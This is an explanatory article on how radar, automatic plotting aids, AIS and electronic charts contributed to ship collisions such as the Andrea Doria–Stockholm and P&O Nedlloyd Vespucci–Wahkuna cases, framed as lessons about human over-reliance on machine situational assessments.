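# Lessons from ship collisions involving radar and other navigation aids for human reliance on AI situational assessments

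## What do a ship's radar, plotter, AIS and electronic chart show?

Mariners call a collision "radar-assisted" when the crew of at least one ship was watching the other on radar and this partly caused the collision. Radar reached the bridges of merchant ships in the 1950s, according to Rutkowski's *Practical Aspects of Using Radar in Maritime Navigation* (2020). Computers that plot the echoes, transponders that broadcast a ship's identity and position, and electronic charts came later. Ships have continued to collide and run aground with all of this equipment switched on, working and showing usable information.

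These accidents are relevant to artificial intelligence because they involve a person deciding how far to trust a machine's situational assessment, a statement of what is nearby, what it is doing and what will happen next. On a ship, that person is the watchkeeper, the officer in charge of navigation at a given time. People who supervise driverless cars, drones or uncrewed vessels now face a similar decision about assessments from AI systems, sometimes within minutes. Whether a watchkeeper trusted an aid too far depends on what the aid had measured and what it had only inferred.

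### What a radar measures

A radar antenna rotates on the mast, sending out very short pulses of radio energy and picking up their echoes. *Radar Navigation*, a chapter of the US government manual Bowditch, gives the formula for distance as range = ½ × c × t, where c is the speed of light (about 162,000 nautical miles per second) and t is the time between pulse and echo. A ship ten miles away returns an echo in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. Miles at sea are nautical miles of 1,852 metres, and a knot is one nautical mile per hour. The bearing, which is the direction of the echo in degrees clockwise from north, comes from where the antenna was pointing and the ship's heading.

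Radar measures range more accurately than bearing, because the beam has some width and smears each echo sideways. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum standards for both measurements. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers sets installed from July 2008, allows a range error of 30 metres or 1% of the range scale in use, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of one degree. At six nautical miles, a one-degree error shifts a target's plotted position sideways by about 194 metres, or roughly one cable (a tenth of a nautical mile).

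The size and brightness of an echo on the screen are also poor guides to what produced it. A large vessel whose hull lies below the radar's horizon can look like a small craft, and several ships close together on nearly the same bearing can look like an island. Bowditch also illustrates a steel tower on a low beach that appears as a ship in a cove, because the beach itself returns no echo. Rutkowski compares radar with eyesight in a table. A person looking out of the window judges distance poorly but sees at once what type of vessel is there and which way it is heading. Radar gives good distances, even through fog and darkness, but doesn't show the vessel's type or heading. An echo also doesn't show what a ship's captain intends, so a ship that is about to turn looks the same as one that will hold its course.

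One turn of the radar antenna shows where objects are but not how they are moving. To work out another vessel's movement, somebody has to mark the position of its echo at several known times and join the marks. Officers used to do this by hand, on a plotting surface over the screen or on a printed polar diagram. When the freight ferry Petunia Seaways collided with the historic motor launch Peggotty in dense fog in 2016, the ferry's radar had detected the launch, but her crew had not plotted it effectively. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 369 (M+F)* (2024), a guidance note on navigating in fog, lists that failure alongside excessive speed and missing sound signals.

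The plotted line is easy to misunderstand because it shows the other ship's movement relative to one's own. The US National Imagery and Mapping Agency's *Radar Navigation and Maneuvering Board Manual* (2001) gives an example. Ship A heads due north at 15 knots. Ship B, four miles astern, steers 026° at 22 knots. On A's screen, with A fixed at the centre, B's echo moves along a line of 064°, 38 degrees from B's heading.

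To find B's true course and speed, the officer adds A's velocity to B's relative velocity, as arrows laid end to end. The manual compares this with wind. A ship steaming north at 15 knots into a 10-knot north wind has 25 knots of wind over the deck, and finding the true wind requires taking out the ship's own movement.

### The closest point of approach

To avoid a collision, a navigator can use the relative line as it is, because it shows how close the two ships will pass if neither changes course or speed. If the line runs through the centre of the screen, the ships will meet. Otherwise, the line's shortest distance from the centre is the distance at which they will pass, called the closest point of approach (CPA). The time until then is the time to closest point of approach (TCPA).

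Let r be the target's position as seen from own ship (a target is any vessel or object the radar has detected), and let v be the relative velocity, which is the target's velocity minus own ship's. After a time t the target will be at r + vt. The length of that arrow is smallest when

TCPA = −(r·v)/|v|²

and the distance at that moment is

CPA = |r + v·TCPA|

The dot stands for the scalar product, which is the product of the two east components plus the product of the two north components. A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If both ships have the same course and speed, v is zero, the distance between them stays constant and TCPA is undefined.

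Suppose own ship steers north at 12 knots, and a target six miles away on bearing 045° steers west, also at 12 knots. In (east, north) coordinates, r is (4.24, 4.24) and v is (−12, 0) − (0, 12) = (−12, −12). So r·v = −101.8 and |v|² = 288, which gives a TCPA of 0.354 hours, or just over 21 minutes. In that time the target moves 4.24 miles west and 4.24 miles south relative to own ship, which puts both ships at the same position, so the CPA is zero.

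Now slow the target to 10 knots and leave everything else alone. The same formulas give a CPA of 0.54 miles after 23 minutes, with the target passing astern. Rutkowski recommends plotting at equal intervals, for instance every six minutes, and at that rate the two cases unfold like this:

| Minutes | Target at 12 knots | Target at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 miles, 045° | 6.0 miles, 045° |
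| 6 | 4.3 miles, 045° | 4.4 miles, 047° |
| 12 | 2.6 miles, 045° | 2.9 miles, 051° |
| 18 | 0.9 miles, 045° | 1.4 miles, 063° |

A bearing that stays the same while the range falls indicates a collision course. But after six minutes the bearings in the two columns differ by less than two degrees, which is not much more than the error the radar standard permits. An officer who has looked at the screen twice can hardly tell a collision from a miss of half a mile. Telling them apart requires observing for longer, and by then the ships are much closer.

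### What ARPA, AIS and ECDIS add

An automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) is a computer that does this plotting and arithmetic. IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) gives its purpose as letting an observer deal with several targets as well as he or she could deal with one by hand. The officer picks out an echo, or marks an area in which the computer picks out echoes, and the computer follows each one from scan to scan. It must handle at least 20 targets, show the trend of a target's motion within one minute and predict that motion within three. For any target the officer selects, it displays six figures: range, bearing, CPA, TCPA, true course and true speed. It also draws a vector, a line showing the target's predicted movement, either relative to own ship or true. An alarm sounds when a tracked target is predicted to pass inside limits of distance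 and time the officer has set. The computer does not give figures or sound this alarm for an echo that neither it nor the officer has picked out.

IMO defines a target's predicted motion as a "linear extrapolation" from past measurements of range and bearing, so the CPA on the screen holds only if both ships keep their course and speed. When either ship turns, the computer takes a few minutes of new echoes to produce steady figures again. ARPA can also simulate a change of course before the officer orders it. In the worked example, a turn of 60 degrees to starboard after six minutes would increase the CPA from zero to about 2.2 miles, provided the turn is quick and the target keeps its course and speed.

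ARPA takes echoes from the radar, own ship's heading from the gyrocompass and its speed from the log or another speed sensor. If the heading or speed is wrong, the true course and speed shown for the target will also be wrong. The CPA on the same display will still be right, as Rutkowski points out, because the computer gets relative motion from the echoes and uses own ship's velocity only to convert that to true motion.

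The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio transponder that receives the identity, position, course, speed, heading, rate of turn and status (such as being at anchor) that another ship broadcasts. It does not measure the other ship itself. AIS fills some of the gaps that radar leaves, above all identity and heading. The position and movement data come from the other ship's own sensors, and the receiving equipment uses them to calculate a CPA. Other entries, including destination, arrival time and draught, are whatever someone last typed in. A vessel with no working transponder does not appear on AIS.

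In February 2026 a large group of European governments, the European Commission and several shipping organisations asked IMO to standardise those three typed fields. Their paper, *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use of shipborne AIS* (2026), found that in 2,115 arrivals in Rotterdam, only 37% of the ships had entered the port's standard code as their destination. The rest had used more than 30 other identifiers. A badly typed destination will rarely cause a collision by itself. The paper's sponsors want officers to make more use of AIS, but they accept that mariners should not rely on it too heavily for critical decisions. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency is stricter. It considers AIS useful for identifying targets early, but advises officers not to base their judgement of collision risk on it.

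Radar and AIS data often share a screen. Under IMO's radar standard, when a tracked echo and an AIS report agree closely enough in position and motion, the display merges them into one symbol and shows the AIS data unless the officer chooses otherwise. If the two later differ too much, the display splits them into two symbols again, and the standard specifies that no alarm should sound.

The electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) is the approved replacement for paper charts. It plots the ship's own position, usually from a satellite receiver, on official charts issued by or for a government's hydrographic office. Officers can lay radar echoes and AIS targets over the chart. The charted depths come from past surveys, and ECDIS does not itself measure the water under the keel.

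The electronic chart's main protection against grounding is the safety contour, a depth line that the officer selects to separate safe water from shallow. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022), the contour defaults to 30 metres if nobody selects one, and to the next deeper line if the chart lacks the chosen depth. The system can give an alarm when the ship is about to pass too close to the contour, but its usefulness depends on the officer, who sets the minimum distance and how far ahead the system checks, and can turn the alarm off. Few, if any, ships yet carry systems that meet this latest standard. It becomes compulsory for new installations in 2029, and UKHO (2025), the UK's hydrographic office, expected no compliant systems in the short term because the tests for approving them did not yet exist.

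### What the rules require of the officer

The Collision Regulations, the international rules of 1972 as amended, apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. Three of the rules govern how an officer should use these aids. Rule 5, as printed in *COLREG* (2026), requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". An officer breaks this rule by watching only the screen or by leaving a useful radar unwatched.

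Rule 7 requires officers to use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and to treat the risk as real if they are in any doubt. They must make proper use of a working radar, which includes scanning at long range and plotting echoes or observing them in some equally systematic way. The rule forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". Under the rule, a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change, but a large ship or a tow may be dangerous even while its bearing changes.

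Rule 19 covers ships that cannot see each other in or near fog, heavy rain or anything else that cuts visibility. Every vessel must go at a safe speed, and power-driven vessels must have their engines ready to manoeuvre immediately. An officer who detects another ship by radar alone must work out whether the ships are getting too close and, if so, act in ample time. As far as possible, the officer should not turn to port for a vessel forward of the beam (ahead of a line straight out from the ship's side), unless overtaking it, and should not turn towards a vessel that is abeam or behind. An officer who hears a fog signal that seems to come from ahead must slow to the lowest speed at which the ship still steers, and stop if necessary, unless the officer has already established that there is no risk of collision.

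In clear weather the rules usually require one ship to give way and the other to hold her course, but in fog both must take avoiding action. In the worked example each ship has the other forward of the beam, so neither should turn to port. The regulations set no minimum CPA. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency leaves that figure to the master (captain) and the company's safety procedures, so the safe distance differs from ship to ship.

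### Accident reports and three kinds of failure

Most of what outsiders know about how crews used these aids comes from government investigators, such as Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the United States' National Transportation Safety Board, and similar bodies in Canada and Australia. Under an IMO code, the state whose flag a ship flies must ensure there is an investigation if the ship is lost, someone dies or the environment is severely damaged. These safety investigations aim to prevent future accidents. Their reports set out causes and recommend changes, but leave blame and legal liability to the courts. When the British branch found "an over reliance on AIS data and VHF communication" (VHF is voice radio) in the 2018 collision of the ANL Wyong and the King Arthur near Gibraltar, it was describing a cause, not ruling on which ship was legally at fault.

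The failures in these reports fall into three kinds. In the first, the output was wrong. For example, a faulty log fed ARPA a false speed, which made the true course shown for every target false too. In the second, the output was correct but the officer misread it, as an officer on ship A would by mistaking the 064° track of B's echo for B's heading. In the third, the officer read a correct output correctly but trusted it beyond its accuracy. An officer would make this mistake by planning to clear another ship by two cables because the screen shows a CPA of two cables, since the 1995 ARPA standard allows errors of five cables or more in its test cases. This third kind is over-reliance, which means acting on a system's output beyond what its accuracy or scope supports.

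Misreading and over-reliance matter most for the comparison with AI, because repairing the equipment would not have prevented either. The categories are not always distinct. When a ship has just begun to turn, the vector showing its movement lags behind and is false at that moment. This case belongs with over-reliance, because the computer is performing as its standard allows and a properly trained officer knows about the lag. A false entry typed into a distant ship's transponder is harder to classify, because the receiver passes it on accurately but the officer reading it sees a wrong output.

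## Did radar make ships safer in fog?

On the night of 25 July 1956 two passenger liners, the Italian Andrea Doria and the Swedish Stockholm, collided off Nantucket on the US east coast, and 51 people died. Both ships had working radars, and each crew had detected the other ship on the screen before anyone could see its lights.

### The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm

Jim Austin, who served in one of the US destroyers that set out for the scene that night, retraces the approach in Professional Mariner. The Andrea Doria was heading west for New York in fog. Her master, Piero Calamai, had reduced speed only slightly, from 23 to 21.8 knots. A radar echo appeared 17 miles away, 4 degrees to starboard. Its bearing drifted slowly to the right, and the officers estimated that the other ship would pass about a mile to starboard. The two ships were closing at about 40 knots, so they had about 25 minutes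 before they met.

The Stockholm was heading east at 18 knots in clear moonlight. Her third officer, Johan-Ernst Carstens-Johannsen, had orders to keep at least a mile from any other ship. He saw an echo at 12 miles, slightly to port, and estimated that it would pass half to three-quarters of a mile off on his port side. This was closer than his orders allowed, but he put off changing course until he could see the ship, and at three miles he still could not. Austin gives both estimates without saying whether either bridge plotted the echo or simply watched its bearing.

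When the ships were about two miles apart, Calamai turned 4 degrees to port to widen the gap on his starboard side. The Stockholm's lookout then reported lights to port, and Carstens-Johannsen turned 20 degrees to starboard to widen the gap on that side. Because the ships were facing each other, both were now turning south. Calamai saw the Stockholm's green starboard light disappear and its red port light appear, which meant it was turning across his bow, and he ordered the wheel hard to port. Carstens-Johannsen ordered hard to starboard and full astern. The Stockholm's bow went deep into the Andrea Doria's starboard side.

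The two radar estimates contradict each other. Ships on opposite courses pass either port to port or starboard to starboard, so the officers on at least one ship had the wrong side. The mistake was easy to make because, on parallel courses, a ship 12 miles away that will pass half a mile off is only 2.4 degrees from the bow. The Stockholm's radar measured bearings from wherever her bow was pointing, and her helmsman tended to let her wander. If the bow was three degrees off course when the officer took a reading, the echo could appear on the wrong side.

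Captain Richard Cahill based his reconstruction in *Collisions and Their Causes* on this weakness. According to Austin, most people think his reconstruction comes closest to the facts. In Cahill's version, the Andrea Doria was slightly to starboard of the Stockholm but seemed to be to port because of radar error and the wandering bow, and Carstens-Johannsen began his turn before he had seen her lights.

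According to PBS's *The Crash of the Andrea Doria and the Stockholm*, the naval engineer John Carrothers instead blamed the radar's range setting, concluding that Carstens-Johannsen thought it was on a 15-mile scale when it was on a 5-mile scale. An echo that seemed to be 12 miles away would then have been four miles away, leaving six minutes instead of 18 before the ships met. The passing distance would also have been a third of what he estimated. But the wrong scale does not change the bearing, so it cannot by itself explain why he thought the other ship was to port.

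A French officer, Commandant Planty, put less weight on the instruments. In a comment printed with Wylie's *The Calvert Methods of Manoeuvring to Avoid Collision at Sea*, he argued that the officers on each bridge had guessed what the other ship would do. Calamai assumed that the Stockholm would hold her course, and Carstens-Johannsen never considered that the Andrea Doria might turn to port.

No court ruled on which of these versions was correct, because the owners settled, ending the case after the deck officers had testified. PBS reports that most people now hold the Stockholm responsible for the fatal error, though some still disagree. The evidence can't establish what Carstens-Johannsen saw on his screen or which scale he had selected.

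The phrase "radar-assisted collision" comes from this period. The Maritime Executive's *How Radar for Merchant Ships Developed* traces it to officers' difficulty with relative-motion displays, but does not say who coined it. A 1999 note in the Journal of Navigation, *Why is There This Urge to Pass 'Close To'?*, applies the phrase to the 1956 disaster and adds that plotting became the norm afterwards.

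### Wylie's collisions

Captain F. J. Wylie, a retired Royal Navy officer who wrote about radar for decades, examined 16 well-documented collisions in fog for *Professional Notes, Notebook and Progress* (1963). Both ships were using radar in 11 of the collisions, and one ship was in the other five. In every case at least one ship accepted a close passing, although there seems to have been room to avoid it. Nearly half the ships kept up full or nearly full speed until the collision or just before it. Wylie found little plotting, and only one or two ships kept even a timed list of ranges and bearings.

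He worked through one pattern in detail, using an invented encounter that closely resembled two or three real ones. Ship B's crew sees ship A on the port bow and decides to pass port to port. The crew makes a series of small turns to starboard to make this easier.

| Time | Range (miles) | Angle of A off B's port bow | Angle after B's turn | Compass bearing of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:48 | 15.4 | 10½° | no turn | 107½° |
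| 09:54 | 13.8 | 9½° | 14½° | 108½° |
| 10:06 | 10.4 | 13½° | 18½° | 109½° |
| 10:18 | 7.1 | 17° | 22° | 111° |
| 10:30 | 3.8 | 19° | 29° | 114° |
| 10:42 | 0.7 | 25° | hard to starboard | 118° |

If A were going to pass safely down B's port side, the angle off B's bow would keep growing. It grows from 10½ to 25 degrees, but only because B keeps turning. Between turns it shrinks, from 14½ to 13½ degrees, from 18½ to 17, from 22 to 19 and from 29 to 25. The compass bearing, which B's turns don't affect, shows that A is crossing ahead from left to right. At 10:45 A rams B amidships. If B had done nothing, the ships would have passed 1.6 miles apart.

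A computer that plots against the compass would have exposed this mistake early. In *The Fully Automatic Radar Plotter in the Context of Some Past Collisions*, Wylie (1977) chose documented collisions at random, including the Andrea Doria's, and asked whether they would still have been likely if one or both ships had carried an automatic plotter. The second part of his review covers six cases.

A review of this kind can show what a plotter would have displayed, but not what the master would have done about it. Wylie himself said in 1963 that the simplest observations would have revealed the danger in most of his 16 cases, and that in some they did. A plotter would have saved those crews work and removed some errors, but it would not have slowed their ships. Wylie was also an advocate for the equipment. When critics warned that a clean computer display would hide errors in the radar, gyrocompass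 and speed input, he replied in *An Examination of Criticisms of Automatic Radar Plotting Systems* that the same errors affect every method of plotting.

### Counting collisions

Case studies contain only the encounters that ended badly, so we can't tell from them whether radar reduced the risk of collision. For that we would need the number of collisions per ship, or better, per ship-hour in fog, for ships with and without radar. Nobody seems to have collected those figures, and in 1960 Wylie thought the relevant figures were "almost impossible to gather".

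The longest series of collision counts is in Cockcroft (1982), *The Circumstances of Sea Collisions*. It covers collisions worldwide between ships of over 100 gross tons on passage, excluding those in harbours, rivers and canals. The casualty service of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, reported 359 of these collisions in 1956–60, 404 in 1966–70 and 334 in 1976–80, with the 1980 figure partly estimated. The series starts after radar had reached merchant ships and ends when automatic radar plotting aids (ARPA) were still new, so it has no figures from before radar and very few from after ARPA. Cockcroft's questionnaire asked whether each ship had radar and was using it, but his published tables do not break down the collisions by those answers.

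The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a collision. Kemp, in *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea* (1973), cites insurers' figures showing that collisions sank or damaged 1,483 ships of over 500 tons in 1970. Cockcroft counts 100 collisions for that year. Most of the difference presumably comes from bumps in docks and rivers, where fog radar has little relevance.

The fleet grew quickly over the same decades. *Statistics of Ship Collisions* (1978) estimates that the number of trading ships in service had doubled since 1950 and that their average length had increased by 40%. It also states that if ships moved at random and never avoided one another, collisions would rise with the square of traffic density and in proportion to the ships' size and speed. Doubling the traffic and lengthening the ships by 40% would therefore multiply collisions by 2² × 1.4, or 5.6, even at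 unchanged speeds. Real ships follow routes and avoid one another, and the growth figures start six years before Cockcroft's counts. Still, a nearly flat collision count in a much larger fleet means that the risk per ship fell.

That trend covers all weathers. For fog alone, *The Statistics of Collisions at Sea* (1963) gives a better measure, the number of collisions per day of fog. In north-west European waters this was 1.2 in 1959, and it had not been rising significantly up to then. Wylie put the growth of the world fleet at about 20% over ten years, so this is mildly encouraging for radar, though the figures cover only one region over a short period.

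Fog nevertheless remained far more dangerous than clear weather. Of the 732 collisions for which Cockcroft had details, 501 happened in visibility of less than two miles, though ships meet such conditions only a small part of the time. He estimated that poor visibility multiplied the probability of collision by several hundred when ships met head-on or nearly so. Barratt (1976), in *Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Restricted Visibility*, found that over 14 years more than 80% of collisions in the Dover Strait occurred in reduced visibility, mostly between ships that carried radar. He cautiously inferred that radar is less effective than eyesight for getting out of a close encounter. But his figures compare fog with clear weather, not ships with radar to ships without it, so radar could still have prevented many collisions in fog.

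### Did crews spend the safety gain on speed?

One explanation for the persistence of fog collisions is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a safeguard exists. *Routing in the North Sea* (1964) welcomed radar because ships that had it could sail faster and arrive earlier, even in fog. Wylie saw the same behaviour as a cause of accidents. He wrote that every ship in his 16 cases that was in fog was acting in a way that would be "highly improbable without radar".

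An engineer who had made some 200 Atlantic crossings, mostly in large American liners, disagreed. In January 1957, he wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute that he could not remember any of his ships slowing down for fog in the open sea, and much of that experience came from before radar. The engine room went to "stand by", but the propellers kept turning at the same rate. He blamed schedules that companies set a year ahead and that required ships to run close to their maximum speed. He thought officers trusted radar too much, but he did not think it had made the liners faster.

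The best measurement of what ships do in fog comes from 28 May 2003, when visibility in part of the English Channel had dropped to between 50 and 100 metres. Of the 19 ships that the French shore station at Jobourg tracked by radar from 10:00 to 14:00, only one slowed down because of the fog. The station recorded each ship's position, course and speed every five minutes. The figure appears in the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *collision between the container ship P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci and the yacht Wahkuna* (2003), a report on a twentieth ship, which hit a yacht that morning at 25 knots.

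This is strong evidence that going fast in fog was normal, at least in that stretch of water on that day. It is weaker evidence for risk compensation, because there is no matching record from before radar and observations from shore cannot show why a ship held her speed. The engineer of 1957 would have predicted much the same result for liners without radar. His explanation still applied to the container ship, whose schedule was based on 24.1 knots between ports and normally allowed no extra time for poor visibility, although her managers said they would support a master who arrived late for safety's sake.

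Instructors on ship-handling simulators told the British investigators that many masters and officers trusted radar too much in confined waters and near port entrances. The investigators thought such officers would probably go faster in fog with radar than in clear weather without it. This opinion concerns the effect of radar itself, but it is not based on measured speeds.

Some of the extra speed is also legitimate. The container ship needed 2.4 miles to stop from 25 knots, and about three cables even from slow ahead. Three cables was several times the distance anyone could see, so a rule of stopping within sight would have kept her from moving at all. The Collision Regulations let a crew take account of radar in choosing a safe speed, provided that they also allow for its limitations. Radar probably led many cargo ship masters to go faster in fog than they would otherwise have dared, though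 the big liners were already going fast in fog without it. Some ships still do. The Swedish Club's *Collision in restricted visibility* (2026), an insurer's case study, describes a ship making 17 knots in poor visibility as she approached a pilot station.

### What else changed

Several other safeguards arrived while radar was spreading, so the fall in collisions per ship cannot simply be credited to radar. The collision rules that came into force in 1954 did not mention radar, according to *Collision Avoidance at Sea, with Special Reference to Radar and Radio-Telephony* (1972). Revised rules took effect in 1965 and 1977. Radar sets improved, and training in their use became part of an officer's certificate.

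The biggest change was probably traffic separation, which gives ships going in opposite directions separate lanes. It began as a voluntary scheme in the Dover Strait in September 1967 and later became compulsory (Cockcroft, 1983, *The Effectiveness of Ship Routing off North West Europe*). The lanes remove head-on meetings, which are the worst kind of encounter in fog. In Cockcroft's 1982 figures, head-on and nearly head-on meetings made up 72% of collisions in poor visibility but only 26% of those in clear weather. He attributed most of the improvement off north-west Europe to the lanes, though in the Dover Strait he also gave some credit to there being less fog.

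The waters off Japan provide a rough comparison. They had no internationally approved lanes, and by 1980 they had many more collisions than any other region. This suggests that the lanes did more than radar to prevent collisions. However, the Japanese figures include collisions that Lloyd's had not reported, nearly all between coasters of under 500 tons. Cockcroft took these from Japanese records and had no such additions for other regions.

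## How accurate is a displayed passing distance?

An officer with an automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) no longer has to plot by hand, but still has to decide how close a pass to accept. The error in the displayed passing distance depends on how long the computer has tracked the target, the type of encounter and whether either ship is manoeuvring.

### Why the figures lag behind a turn

Single radar echoes are too imprecise for measuring a ship's speed. In the 1995 ARPA standard, IMO assumed that the point on a 200-metre ship that reflects the radar pulse moves along the ship's length with a standard deviation of 30 metres. If the antenna turns once every three seconds, the errors in two successive positions combine to about 42 metres, which is a speed error of about 27 knots. Over three minutes, the same position error adds less than half a knot. The computer therefore has to combine many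 scans to estimate course and speed.

One common method is the alpha-beta filter. On each scan the computer predicts where the echo should be, compares this with where it is, and corrects its estimates by a fraction of the difference. If x is the estimated position, v the estimated velocity and T the time between scans, the steps are:

predicted x = old x + old v × T

new x = predicted x + α × (measured x − predicted x)

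new v = old v + (β/T) × (measured x − predicted x)

The designer chooses α and β. Small values suppress the jitter, but they also delay the response to a real manoeuvre, because the first few scans of a turn look like more jitter. Suppose a yacht sailing at 7.5 knots stops dead, with illustrative values of 0.19 for α, 0.01 for β and three seconds between scans. The computed speed is still 5.2 knots after half a minute, 2.7 knots after a minute and about half a knot after two minutes.

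Even more elaborate filters, which also estimate acceleration, lag behind a manoeuvring target, according to Jeong, Njonjo and Pan (2017), in *A Study on the Performance Comparison of Three Optimal Alpha-Beta-Gamma Filters*. Furuno's radar manual, *ARP Operation*, gives the lag in a target's displayed course as 15 to 30 seconds when the relative speed is high. IMO allows longer, with limits of one minute for the trend and three for the predicted motion, and these start again when either ship completes a manoeuvre. The figures can therefore remain unsettled for as long as a target keeps slowing or turning.

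### What the standards allow

The 1995 standard sets its limits for four test encounters. In three of them, the target starts eight miles away and closes at 20 knots. The last row of the table gives the limits for radars installed since July 2008, as listed in Juszkiewicz (2016), *Verification of the accuracy requirements for relative course*.

| Encounter | Own ship's speed | CPA error allowed after 1 minute | CPA error allowed after 3 minutes |
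|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting end-on | 10 knots | 1.6 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Target crossing from starboard | 5 knots | 1.8 miles | 0.7 miles |
| Target crossing from starboard | 25 knots | 2.0 miles | 0.7 miles |
| Target one mile ahead, drawing away | 10 knots | no limit given | no limit given |
| Radars installed since July 2008 | up to 30 knots | 1.0 mile | 0.3 miles |

The target in the fourth row is already at its closest point, so there is no CPA left to predict.

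These are 95% values, meaning that the displayed CPA must lie within the stated distance of the true one in 95 cases out of 100. The standard does not limit the error in the other five. The values apply only to steady tracking, with both ships on straight courses at constant speed. According to IMO's newer standard, accuracy may fall significantly during or shortly after a manoeuvre by either ship.

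The 1995 limits repeat those in *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPA)* (1979), which IMO issued under its earlier name, IMCO. Both documents equate the limits with the best possible manual plotting on a ship rolling ten degrees each way. The limits are based on assumed errors in the radar, gyrocompass and log. According to a note in the US version of the rules, which FindLaw reproduces, those assumptions came out of discussions with government agencies and manufacturers. The table therefore gives a minimum that manufacturers agreed they could meet, and a good set in calm water may do much better.

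### One knot of error

In the earlier collision example, own ship steers north and a target six miles away on bearing 045° steers west, both at 12 knots. If the plotter estimates the target's speed as 11 knots and all its other estimates are correct, the relative velocity becomes (−11, −12) instead of (−12, −12). The formulas then give a TCPA of 22.1 minutes and a CPA of 0.26 miles, so the screen shows the target passing about a quarter of a mile astern.

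There is a shorter way to reach the same figure. For a target on a collision course,

displayed CPA = range × sin(error in relative course)

The speed error changes the relative course by 2.5 degrees, which gives a CPA error of 6 × sin 2.5°, or 0.26 miles. Every error in this example is within the 1995 limits for a crossing target, which after three minutes allow errors of 4.4 degrees in relative course, one minute in TCPA and one knot in true speed. A plotter with no fault could therefore show a near miss when the ships are going to collide. A newer radar would have to estimate the speed more accurately, but a CPA error of 0.26 miles would still be acceptable.

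The sine formula also shows that the newer standard's limits are inconsistent. The standard allows errors of three degrees in relative course and 0.3 miles in CPA, but a three-degree error produces a CPA error of 0.3 miles at a range of 5.7 miles, and more beyond that. At 12 miles, the distance to which the radar must be able to track, the CPA error is 0.63 miles. Juszkiewicz simulated 36 collision courses and concluded that a set could not meet all the limits within three minutes if the officer began tracking the target beyond about six miles. His result assumes that the computer derives the CPA from the relative course, which manufacturers are not required to do. He also points out that the newer standard no longer describes test encounters, so officers may assume that the 0.3-mile limit applies in every situation.

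### The P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci and the Wahkuna

On the morning of 28 May 2003, the 277-metre container ship P&O Nedlloyd Vespucci was heading west-south-west through the English Channel at 25 knots. Fog hid the bow from the bridge, but like nearly every ship around it, the Vespucci had not slowed down. Its master had been awake since four o'clock the previous afternoon and on the bridge for 14 hours. The 14.5-metre yacht Wahkuna, with five people aboard, was crossing from the Cherbourg peninsula towards Southampton at about 7.5 knots. Its owner and skipper had more than 40 years' sailing experience.

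At about 10:40 another small contact on the master's port bow had a CPA of less than one cable, so he turned about ten degrees to starboard to widen the gap and then returned to his course. Soon afterwards a second contact, the Wahkuna, appeared on the port bow at five to six miles. He estimated that it would cross eight cables ahead and took no action.

Eight cables (0.8 miles) was the distance at which the yacht would cross the ship's bow, and the CPA was much smaller. The ship's speed of 25 knots made up most of the relative motion, so the yacht's echo was moving down the screen at only about 14 degrees to the ship's course line. After crossing ahead, the yacht would have passed down the starboard side with a CPA of about 0.2 miles (0.8 × sin 14°). The Marine Accident Investigation Branch put the CPA at two to three cables. The master's standing orders set a safe CPA of one mile or more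 in open sea.

The yacht's skipper had been watching the ship on radar since it was six miles away. When it was three miles away, he decided they were on a collision course, took the wheel and slowed to one or two knots. Later he took the engine out of gear. He and another crew member looked at the radar and agreed that the ship would pass a mile and a half ahead.

On the ship's ARPA, the contact slowed quickly at a range of 1.5 to 2 miles and its vector swung to the north-east. Its displayed speed fell to zero and its CPA changed to two cables on the port side. The master was worried enough to put the second officer on the wheel, but he kept the same course and speed because he could not tell what the yacht would do next.

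The yacht's crew heard a fog signal and then saw a bow 50 to 60 metres away. At 25 knots the ship covered that distance in less than five seconds. The skipper put the engine ahead and the wheel hard to starboard, but the ship's underwater bulb tore off the first three metres of the yacht's hull, and the mast came down. Nobody was hurt, and the crew took to a liferaft. Their locating beacon did not work, and they drifted in the shipping lane for five and a half hours until a ferry saw one of their flares.

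The master watched the contact pass and thought it was two cables clear. When it was well astern, the ARPA showed its speed as three knots, so he supposed it was continuing its voyage and deleted the target. His lookout on the port bridge wing had seen and heard nothing. When the French authorities later asked, he told them that a target had passed on his port quarter at two cables. Investigators boarded the ship in Hong Kong and found paint the same colour as the yacht on the ship's starboard bow.

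### Four causes of error

Since the vessels hit each other, the true CPA was zero. The investigators listed four conditions that make an ARPA less accurate, and all four were present:

- Own ship is moving fast, and the computer depends on her sensors for her course and speed.
- The target is slow compared with own ship.
- Either vessel keeps changing course or speed.
- The speed input is over the ground, in an area with strong tidal streams.

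Compass and log errors matter because any error in own ship's velocity carries over into the target's calculated true velocity. On a ship doing 25 knots, IMO's assumed errors of half a degree in the compass and half a knot in the log put an error of about half a knot into the true velocity calculated for every target. That hardly matters if the target is another fast ship, but a yacht that has almost stopped can appear to be moving in nearly any direction.

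The fourth condition concerns what mariners call stabilisation. A sea-stabilised display uses the ship's own compass heading and speed through the water, so each target's true vector shows its movement through the water, which is close to its heading. A ground-stabilised display uses the ship's movement over the seabed, so the vectors include the effect of the tide. A yacht steering 009° at 7.5 knots through the water, in a two-knot stream setting south-west, moves over the ground at six knots towards 358°. An officer who took that vector for the yacht's heading would be 11 degrees out, and might misjudge which side of the yacht was facing him.

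The IMO requires an ARPA to offer both modes and show which is in use, and it advises using speed through the water for avoiding collisions. The container ship's radars were taking speed from GPS, although the crew could have selected the log.

The investigators did not distinguish what each of these causes would affect. The speed input probably had little effect on the CPA, which is calculated from relative motion. Using speed over the ground could have misled the master about the yacht's heading, but it does not explain a CPA of two cables.

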